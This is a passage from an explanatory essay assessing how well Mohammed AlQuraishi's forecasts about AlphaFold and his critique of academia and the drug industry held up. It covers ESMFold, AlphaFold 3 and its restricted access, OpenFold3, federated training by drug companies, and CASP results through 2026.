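AlphaFold 2 reduced the problem but didn't remove it. At CASP14, its accuracy on FM targets didn't fall as alignments got shallower, whereas the accuracy of the best methods in 2016 and 2018 had. One target was ORF8, a protein from the Covid-19 virus that differs greatly even from its counterpart in the first SARS virus. DeepMind's search found only 19 aligned sequences, and the first predictions had low confidence. The team added five more sequences and used a modified network that could propose several structures. The submitted model scored 87, against about 43 for the next best group.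 On a much larger set of proteins, however, DeepMind found that accuracy still depended on the alignment when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences.

Protein language models use no alignment at prediction time. They are trained on millions of sequences with some residues hidden, which they learn to fill in. Doing this well requires learning which residues tend to occur together, and researchers found they could extract contacts from the trained network. AlQuraishi's group used such a model in RGN2, the successor to the system that had done badly at CASP13. *Single-sequence protein structure prediction using a language model and deep learning* (Chowdhury, Bouatta and colleagues, 2022) reports that RGN2 beat AlphaFold 2 on orphan proteins, which have no known relatives, and on some classes of designed proteins.

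Meta built a larger system called ESMFold. *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model* (Lin, Akin and colleagues, 2023) reports that ESMFold had an average TM-score of 0.68 on a set of CASP14 targets, against 0.85 for AlphaFold 2 with alignments. On an easier set the scores were much closer, at 0.83 and 0.88. ESMFold did worse on sequences whose missing amino acids its language model predicted poorly. This suggests that ESMFold still depends on knowledge of protein families, but stores it in its parameters instead of getting it from an alignment.

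Mutations turned out to be harder. In the 2020 post, AlQuraishi wrote that a month earlier he would have expected AlphaFold 2 to handle them badly, but was no longer sure. Later evidence supported his earlier expectation. Buel and Walters (2022), in *Can AlphaFold2 predict the impact of missense mutations on structure?*, tested single mutations that experiments had shown to disrupt a protein's fold, and AlphaFold 2 still predicted the normal fold. The twenty-year forecast was far too pessimistic for many orphan and designed proteins, for which useful predictions arrived within four years, but the essay's doubts about mutations were still justified in 2022.

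### Accuracy in the drug pocket

Designing a small-molecule drug requires an accuracy of about 1 Å in the pocket where the drug binds. AlQuraishi wrote in the essay that it was unclear whether the field had made "any detectable progress" towards that accuracy.

AlphaFold 2 made progress toward predictions useful for drug design, but not enough. Its median error over all atoms, including side chains, was 2.1 Å. However, Moult and colleagues describe three targets that contain zinc or heme, a molecule with iron in it, where AlphaFold 2 predicted the shape of the surrounding protein correctly even though it left out the zinc and heme. In his 2020 post, AlQuraishi cautioned that drug designers usually need the structure of the protein with the drug bound to it, and AlphaFold 2 could only predict the protein by itself.

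AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure of a protein and a bound small molecule together. In *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) tested it on 428 such complexes, and it placed the small molecule within 2 Å of its true position in about 76% of them. That was a large advance over conventional docking programs, but 2 Å is twice the error that AlQuraishi said drug design could tolerate.

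Independent tests found that the accuracy depends heavily on similarity to the training data. In *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar systems on about 2,600 complexes newer than the training data. The systems did well on complexes that resembled ones they had been trained on, and much worse on unfamiliar ones. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) replaced with glycine all the residues that hold a molecule in its pocket, which removes most of the contacts that keep it there. The systems often still put the molecule in the same place. Unfamiliar cases matter most to a chemist working on a new kind of drug or an unusual pocket, so the essay's caution still applied to that work in 2025.

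### Folding pathways and movement

The last forecast was that the full folding problem remained "very far from being solved". The problem covers the path a protein chain takes to its final shape and the relative energies of the similar shapes it can switch between. AlQuraishi considered it arguably the most important problem for predicting what proteins do. After CASP14, he still called it a scientific problem that might take 5, 10 or 100 years to solve, but thought most of the other open problems had become engineering problems.

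A CASP14 target shows why a good static prediction isn't enough. LmrP is a bacterial protein that pumps molecules across the cell membrane by switching between an inward-opening shape and an outward-opening one. AlphaFold 2's first five models were almost identical. DeepMind's team knew from the biology to look for the other shape, and tried to get it by supplying only known structures that had it. These had little effect because the alignment of 5,702 sequences outweighed them. The second shape appeared only after the team cut the alignment to 30 sequences. They submitted models of both shapes, and the experimental structure matched the third model on their list.

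*Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral, Nissley and Deane, 2022) tested whether the stages in which AlphaFold 2 builds a structure resemble real folding. It compared intermediate structures from AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs with laboratory data on how proteins fold. The programs captured some information about the folding pathway, but predicted it less well than a trivial method based on features such as chain length.

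Researchers have made more progress on the range of shapes that a folded protein takes. *Scalable emulation of protein equilibrium ensembles with generative deep learning* (Lewis, Hempel and colleagues, 2025) describes BioEmu, a system from Microsoft. It was trained on known structures, measurements of protein stability and more than 200 milliseconds of simulated molecular motion, which is a very large amount for such simulations. BioEmu generates thousands of possible shapes per hour on one graphics processor, roughly in the proportions in which they should occur. It estimates differences in energy to within about 1 kilocalorie per mole, which is accurate enough to be useful. This addresses the part of AlQuraishi's problem that concerns relative energies. But BioEmu draws each shape independently, so its output doesn't show the order in which a protein moves through the shapes or how long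 each step takes.

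## Why academia and pharma were beaten: the argument and its later record

In the second half of the essay, which he warned would be "quite the rant", AlQuraishi asked why nobody else had done what DeepMind did. He thought many academics at CASP13 had first feared that DeepMind had some brilliant insight, then felt relieved that its ideas were close to their own, and then played down the result as incremental work backed by Alphabet's money. He wanted them to be more self-critical.

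The rant found readers outside the field. Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 "What just happened?"* (2018) quoted the attack on drug companies within weeks. In February 2019 the *New York Times* reported AlQuraishi's gloom on arriving at the conference and the drug companies' replies. Tony's *DeepMind Artificial Intelligence Program Wins World Cup of Biochemical Research!* (2019) excerpts that article at length. AlQuraishi later called the attention "entirely undeserved" and said he kept finding himself the spokesperson for a whole field.

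### The case against academic science

AlQuraishi began by pointing out that about ten people at DeepMind had beaten dozens of academic groups, which had perhaps a few hundred researchers between them and had worked on structure prediction for decades. He called this a "serious indictment of academic science". DeepMind's earlier success at the board game Go was less embarrassing, he argued, because only a handful of researchers had worked on that problem and it had no direct use.

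The comparison makes academia look worse than it was. DeepMind's team of ten joined late in a long collective effort. It could start from everything the other groups had published, including the co-evolution methods, and it trained on structures that experimenters had placed in a public database.

AlQuraishi also blamed secrecy. He quoted the biologist Marc Kirschner's comparison of creative science to a hunter-gatherer society and agreed with it, but complained that each small band defended its territory at all costs. Structure-prediction groups guarded their discoveries until each CASP was over, so the field could learn from its own work only once every two years, while machine-learning groups share results every few months. He thought Xu and Zhang, for example, knew enough between them to build something that might have rivalled AlphaFold. DeepMind's team could presumably share results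 internally all the time.

The case of Xu and Zhang fits this argument well. Xu's preprint appeared before the results, but after the groups had submitted their predictions. It's less clear how much of the secrecy CASP caused, because academics in many fields hold back work until they can get credit for it.

AlQuraishi wanted to keep CASP, since DeepMind's win would have been far less convincing without it. He also wanted groups to test their methods between contests, on standard datasets such as his own ProteinNet, and to publish the results with their code. CASP began when few researchers knew how to keep test proteins out of their training data, and he thought most now did.

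Finally, academic laboratories had almost no software engineers on competitive salaries. AlQuraishi believed that much of AlphaFold's success came from training a large network efficiently, which is mainly a software problem. This explanation is doubtful for AlphaFold 1, because Xu's much shallower network predicted contacts about as well. It is more convincing for AlphaFold 2, which AlQuraishi later called a "marvel of engineering".

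### Money, computers and "fast and focused" teams

The obvious alternative explanation for DeepMind's win is its wealth. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, told the *New York Times* that computing power let his team "try many more ideas, often in parallel". AlQuraishi partly agreed, crediting AlphaFold 1's simple design in part to fast trial and error. He reported that training AlphaFold 2 took about 128 of Google's specialised chips several weeks, a lot of computing by academic standards. That figure excludes the designs the team tried and discarded.

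But money can't be the whole explanation, because the drug companies had plenty of it too. Baker's laboratory improved on AlphaFold 1's approach within about a year, while Tencent, a very large company, didn't come close to AlphaFold 2 at CASP14.

In the 2020 post, AlQuraishi gave most of the credit to the people on the AlphaFold 2 team. He thought the next most important factor was how DeepMind organised research. Its scientists had little administrative work and stayed in the same job for years, whereas a university laboratory constantly loses trained students and postdocs, because its purpose is to train them. DeepMind's scientists also worked towards one goal. Eighteen people shared first authorship of the AlphaFold 2 abstract, which would make little sense in a university, where researchers need to build individual reputations. He called this approach "fast and focused" and suggested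 that funders try it on other well-defined problems, perhaps in climate science.

AlQuraishi said that most of his 2018 explanation still held, but the emphasis had moved. In 2018 he mostly blamed the lack of sharing between groups, which more frequent publication could fix. He later put more weight on university laboratories' lack of permanent staff and a common goal, which publishing more often wouldn't fix.

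AlQuraishi also thought the fast and focused style had drawbacks. It is good for answering questions but bad for finding them, which is the interesting part of most biology. It also moves too fast for other ideas to develop. If AlphaFold had taken ten years instead of four, several laboratories would probably have published different partial solutions, some of them useful for other problems. Once one team has solved a problem, a second solution is hard to publish. He still preferred having AlphaFold 2 to the "thousand flowers" that might have bloomed without it.

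Later developments are consistent with this worry. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, most groups that predicted complexes in 2024 used AlphaFold 3 or AlphaFold-Multimer, a version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, as their core program. On their page for the next contest, the organisers write that the 2024 results suggest "a performance plateau" (Protein Structure Prediction Center, *CASP17*, 2026). The blogger couteiral writes in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that a breakthrough of this size would normally lead to many further improvements, but this one didn't. None of this proves that DeepMind's speed was the cause. A slower and more varied field might have reached the same plateau, for instance because there are too few experimental structures of complexes to train on.

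### The case against the drug companies

AlQuraishi was harsher about the drug companies. They had hundreds of thousands of employees, and structure prediction was "of far greater importance" to them than to Alphabet, yet they had spent almost nothing on it. He called their basic research groups "laughable" and their executives "clueless, rudderless, and asleep at the helm". (The original text named Merck among the offenders, as Macdrifter's quotation shows, but the name later disappeared.)

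He supported this with a thought experiment in which no technology company had ever funded research on image recognition, and a drug company entered ImageNet, a well-known image recognition contest, and beat everyone. AlQuraishi thought this scenario was absurd, because technology companies do broad basic research and would never neglect a problem so close to their business. But roughly the same thing had happened at CASP13, with the industries reversed.

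He anticipated two objections. The first was that images matter more to technology companies than protein structures do to drug companies. He replied that drug companies evidently value structures, since some keep private collections of crystal structures that rival or exceed the public database for certain protein families. The second was that machine learning isn't a drug company's expertise, and he responded by asking, "Why isn't it?"

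Merck responded in the *New York Times* that its researchers expected any benefit from protein folding to be years away, and that it was already applying deep learning elsewhere in drug discovery. Novartis compared its adoption of such methods to "turning a big ship". David Baker called solving structure prediction a first step and thought designing new proteins would matter more for drugs.

In *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, published in Chemistry World, the longtime drug researcher and blogger Derek Lowe made the fullest case that structures matter less than outsiders think. He wrote that a missing structure is very rarely what holds up a drug project. Chemists may get ideas from a structure, but they decide what to make next by testing each compound on the purified protein or on living cells. Later tests show how the body absorbs and breaks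 down the compound and whether it is toxic, which chemists can't learn from the protein's structure. About 85% of drugs then fail in clinical trials, because they act on the wrong target or have effects that nobody expected. At that rate a company has to take almost seven drugs into trials for each one that succeeds, and better structures might get them there sooner but wouldn't reduce the number needed.

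Lowe's argument is strong for the projects that companies run, but companies may avoid projects for which they have no protein structure. The protein informatics blog Blopig describes finding the structure as a bottleneck in structure-based drug discovery, though only one factor among several. In *What DeepMind's leap means for structure-based drug developers* (2021), BioCentury similarly expected AlphaFold mainly to open up more proteins to this approach.

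AlQuraishi largely agreed with Lowe about the near term. In the 2020 post he wrote that AlphaFold 2 would most likely not change drug discovery soon, since most of the cost comes in the later stages. He explained that he thought a fundamental problem in biochemistry should interest the companies because a serious basic research programme attracts talented people, especially in machine learning, and that he had never criticised them for missing an immediate use. He thought Google benefited from DeepMind in the same way, because DeepMind's ideas and people fed into the rest of the company.

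That is a fair account of part of the essay, which had already warned that ambitious researchers would now go to DeepMind instead of a drug company. But the ImageNet comparison also requires structure prediction to be close to the drug business, and if Lowe is right, it isn't as close as AlQuraishi suggested. Lowe's objection weakens the argument about talent less. Google had no commercial need for a program that plays Go, but building one still helped DeepMind attract the people who later worked on proteins.

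### Whether academics got only "mere breadcrumbs"

AlQuraishi's colleagues worried that industrial laboratories would do all the best research, with "mere breadcrumbs left for academic groups". He didn't know whether this would happen but thought some version of it might. He advised academics to choose problems that needed new concepts more than large resources.

How much was left for them to do depended partly on what DeepMind released. In 2018 it had no plans to publish AlphaFold's source code. It later became more open, and then less so.

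| System | What DeepMind shared at first | What it shared later |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1 | Two detailed talks at CASP13 | The trained networks, in 2020, but not the code needed to prepare a new protein for them |
| AlphaFold 2 | A vague talk at CASP14 | The method and trained network, in 2021, at first for non-commercial use only |
| AlphaFold 3 | A website with a daily limit | The code and trained network, for approved non-commercial users |

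AlQuraishi complained that the CASP14 talk "barely resembled a methods talk" and that such secrecy would lose DeepMind goodwill. The company made up for much of this in July 2021. ICR's *Reflecting on DeepMind's AlphaFold artificial intelligence success* (2021) describes how DeepMind published the detailed method and released predicted structures for almost 99% of human proteins.

AlphaFold 3, announced in May 2024, was different because Alphabet now had its own drug company, Isomorphic Labs. Hassabis had founded it in 2021, and it helped develop the new system. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* reports that Isomorphic got full access and the right to commercial use, while everyone else had to use the website. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter criticising *Nature* for publishing the paper without the details needed to check it. DeepMind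 then raised the website's limit to 20 predictions a day and promised to release the trained network to academics within six months. It did so, but grants access "at Google DeepMind's sole discretion", and users may not train the network further on their own data. Pushmeet Kohli, DeepMind's head of AI science, said the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's plans for commercial drug discovery.

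In 2020 AlQuraishi had predicted something close to this. He expected DeepMind to work seriously on how proteins bind small molecules, and suspected that commercial interests might keep some of that work entirely private.

The restrictions didn't hold others back for long. The start-up Chai Discovery released its own version of AlphaFold 3 in September 2024, and a laboratory at MIT released Boltz-1 under an open licence in November. Stephanie Wankowicz of Vanderbilt University, who helped write the letter, said in Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* that such copies had come close but weren't exact. Woody Sherman, who chairs the executive committee of AlQuraishi's OpenFold project, explained that some important settings are in neither the published code nor the paper. More open models followed in 2026. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands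 on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) reports on an open-source protein atlas made with ESMFold2. *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026) describes an open model released with 717 new structures of proteins bound to molecules.

Academics also went back to winning CASP, usually with DeepMind's tools. Nature's *After AlphaFold* (2022) described CASP15 as still in AlphaFold's "long shadow". At CASP16, one academic laboratory, Yang's, produced the top three entries for single proteins, according to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, and many groups used AlphaFold 3 effectively. For complexes, the best groups improved clearly on the standard AlphaFold programs by giving them better alignments, modelling only the relevant parts of a sequence, and generating very many candidates to choose from.

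At CASP17, whose results came out in Rome at the end of November 2026, a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, list wins for single proteins, complexes overall, and immune complexes such as an antibody attached to its target. The team also came first in predicting how many copies of each chain a complex contains. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel on the Tianhe supercomputer and picks the best of their structures. The list comes from the supercomputing centre, so it leaves out the categories that other teams won. It does show a university group leading the field, although the group used far more computing power than it would have needed for the work AlQuraishi had recommended to academics.

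Researchers didn't abandon the field either. The Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) counts 269 registered groups, compared with 98 at CASP13. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because one laboratory can enter several groups and CASP now covers RNA and other molecules. Still, AlQuraishi seems to have been right that DeepMind's success would attract people to the subject.

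So academics got a good deal more than breadcrumbs, but they did much of their best work by extending or copying DeepMind's systems. For a time, even CASP needed the company's help. In July 2025, a user of a message board run by Baker's laboratory quoted a news report that DeepMind had made a one-time gift to keep CASP going for about 12 months (boboviz, 2025).

### Whether the drug companies woke up

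In 2018, AlQuraishi hoped that DeepMind might "wake pharmas from their deep slumber", though he thought changing the industry would probably take a Silicon Valley-style newcomer. Isomorphic Labs was such a newcomer, and its exclusive rights gave other drug companies a reason to pay for an alternative like the one AlQuraishi was already building.

AlQuraishi founded OpenFold in 2021 with Nazim Bouatta and Gustaf Ahdritz. Its first aim was to recreate the parts of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had not released, mainly the training code and the alignments used for training. The team released both in June 2022, after using four million hours of donated computing time on the alignments. The training code allowed researchers to study how the network learns, and the team found that it reached 90% of its final accuracy in the first 3% of its training. On the day of the release, OpenFold announced that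 drug companies would help pay for further work in return for a say in its direction.

OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3, came out as a preview in October 2025. The OpenFold Consortium trained it on more than 300,000 experimental structures and over 13 million predicted ones, and anyone may use it commercially or retrain it. Mallory Tollefson, the project's business manager, estimated that it had used about $17 million worth of donated computing by then, and AlQuraishi put the cost of creating the data alone at about $15 million. Understanding AI points out that splitting a cost like this among 37 members is cheaper than licensing a model from a company like Isomorphic. An equal split would be about $460,000 each, but the donations came from many sources, so the drug companies didn't provide all of the computing.

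OpenFold also addressed some of AlQuraishi's complaints about academia. It brings several laboratories together on one goal and employs full-time software engineers, including one who used to work at Google.

Five companies went further and trained OpenFold3 on their own secret data. Only about 2% of the public structures in the model's training data include a drug-like molecule, according to Robin Röhm, chief executive of Apheris, the Berlin company that ran the project. Drug companies have thousands more such structures in the private collections that AlQuraishi mentioned in his essay. AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb and Takeda each contributed several thousand.

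They used federated learning, which lets the companies train one model without showing each other their data. Each company trains a copy on its own computers and sends a central server only the changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the changes and returns the updated model to every company, and the cycle repeats. In the simplest version, the server averages the changes, so if the five companies' copies raise one parameter by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, that parameter rises by 0.03 in the shared model.

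Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes a training run that lasted nearly a month on 80 high-end graphics processors, 16 for each company. The server combined the companies' changes to the model after every ten training steps, and had to wait for the slowest company before it could do so. Apheris reports that the resulting model beat both the public OpenFold3 and every model in the comparison that a single company had trained alone. But it gives no scores, and it sells the technology, so it has an interest in the outcome. Only the companies that supplied data can use the model.

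These projects show that drug companies now take structure prediction seriously. But AlQuraishi had asked them to do basic research themselves, in groups good enough to attract the best people in machine learning. In OpenFold, companies mostly provide money, computing and feedback, and in return get early access and a vote on priorities. Groups at Columbia, Seoul National University and the US government's Lawrence Livermore laboratory led the building of the model. The consortium is meant partly to spare each company from developing its own basic model. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted effort and fits the essay's plea for sharing, but it also gives companies less reason to build the research groups AlQuraishi wanted. Company scientists did more in the federated project, where they prepared the data and helped to run the training, but they were adapting a model that others had designed.

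Sherman told Science News not to expect dramatic changes in drug discovery yet, and called OpenFold3 "a starting point". AlQuraishi stayed at a university instead of founding a company. He told Understanding AI that he wanted to work on basic questions even if they made no money right away, and he hopes eventually to simulate an entire living cell.
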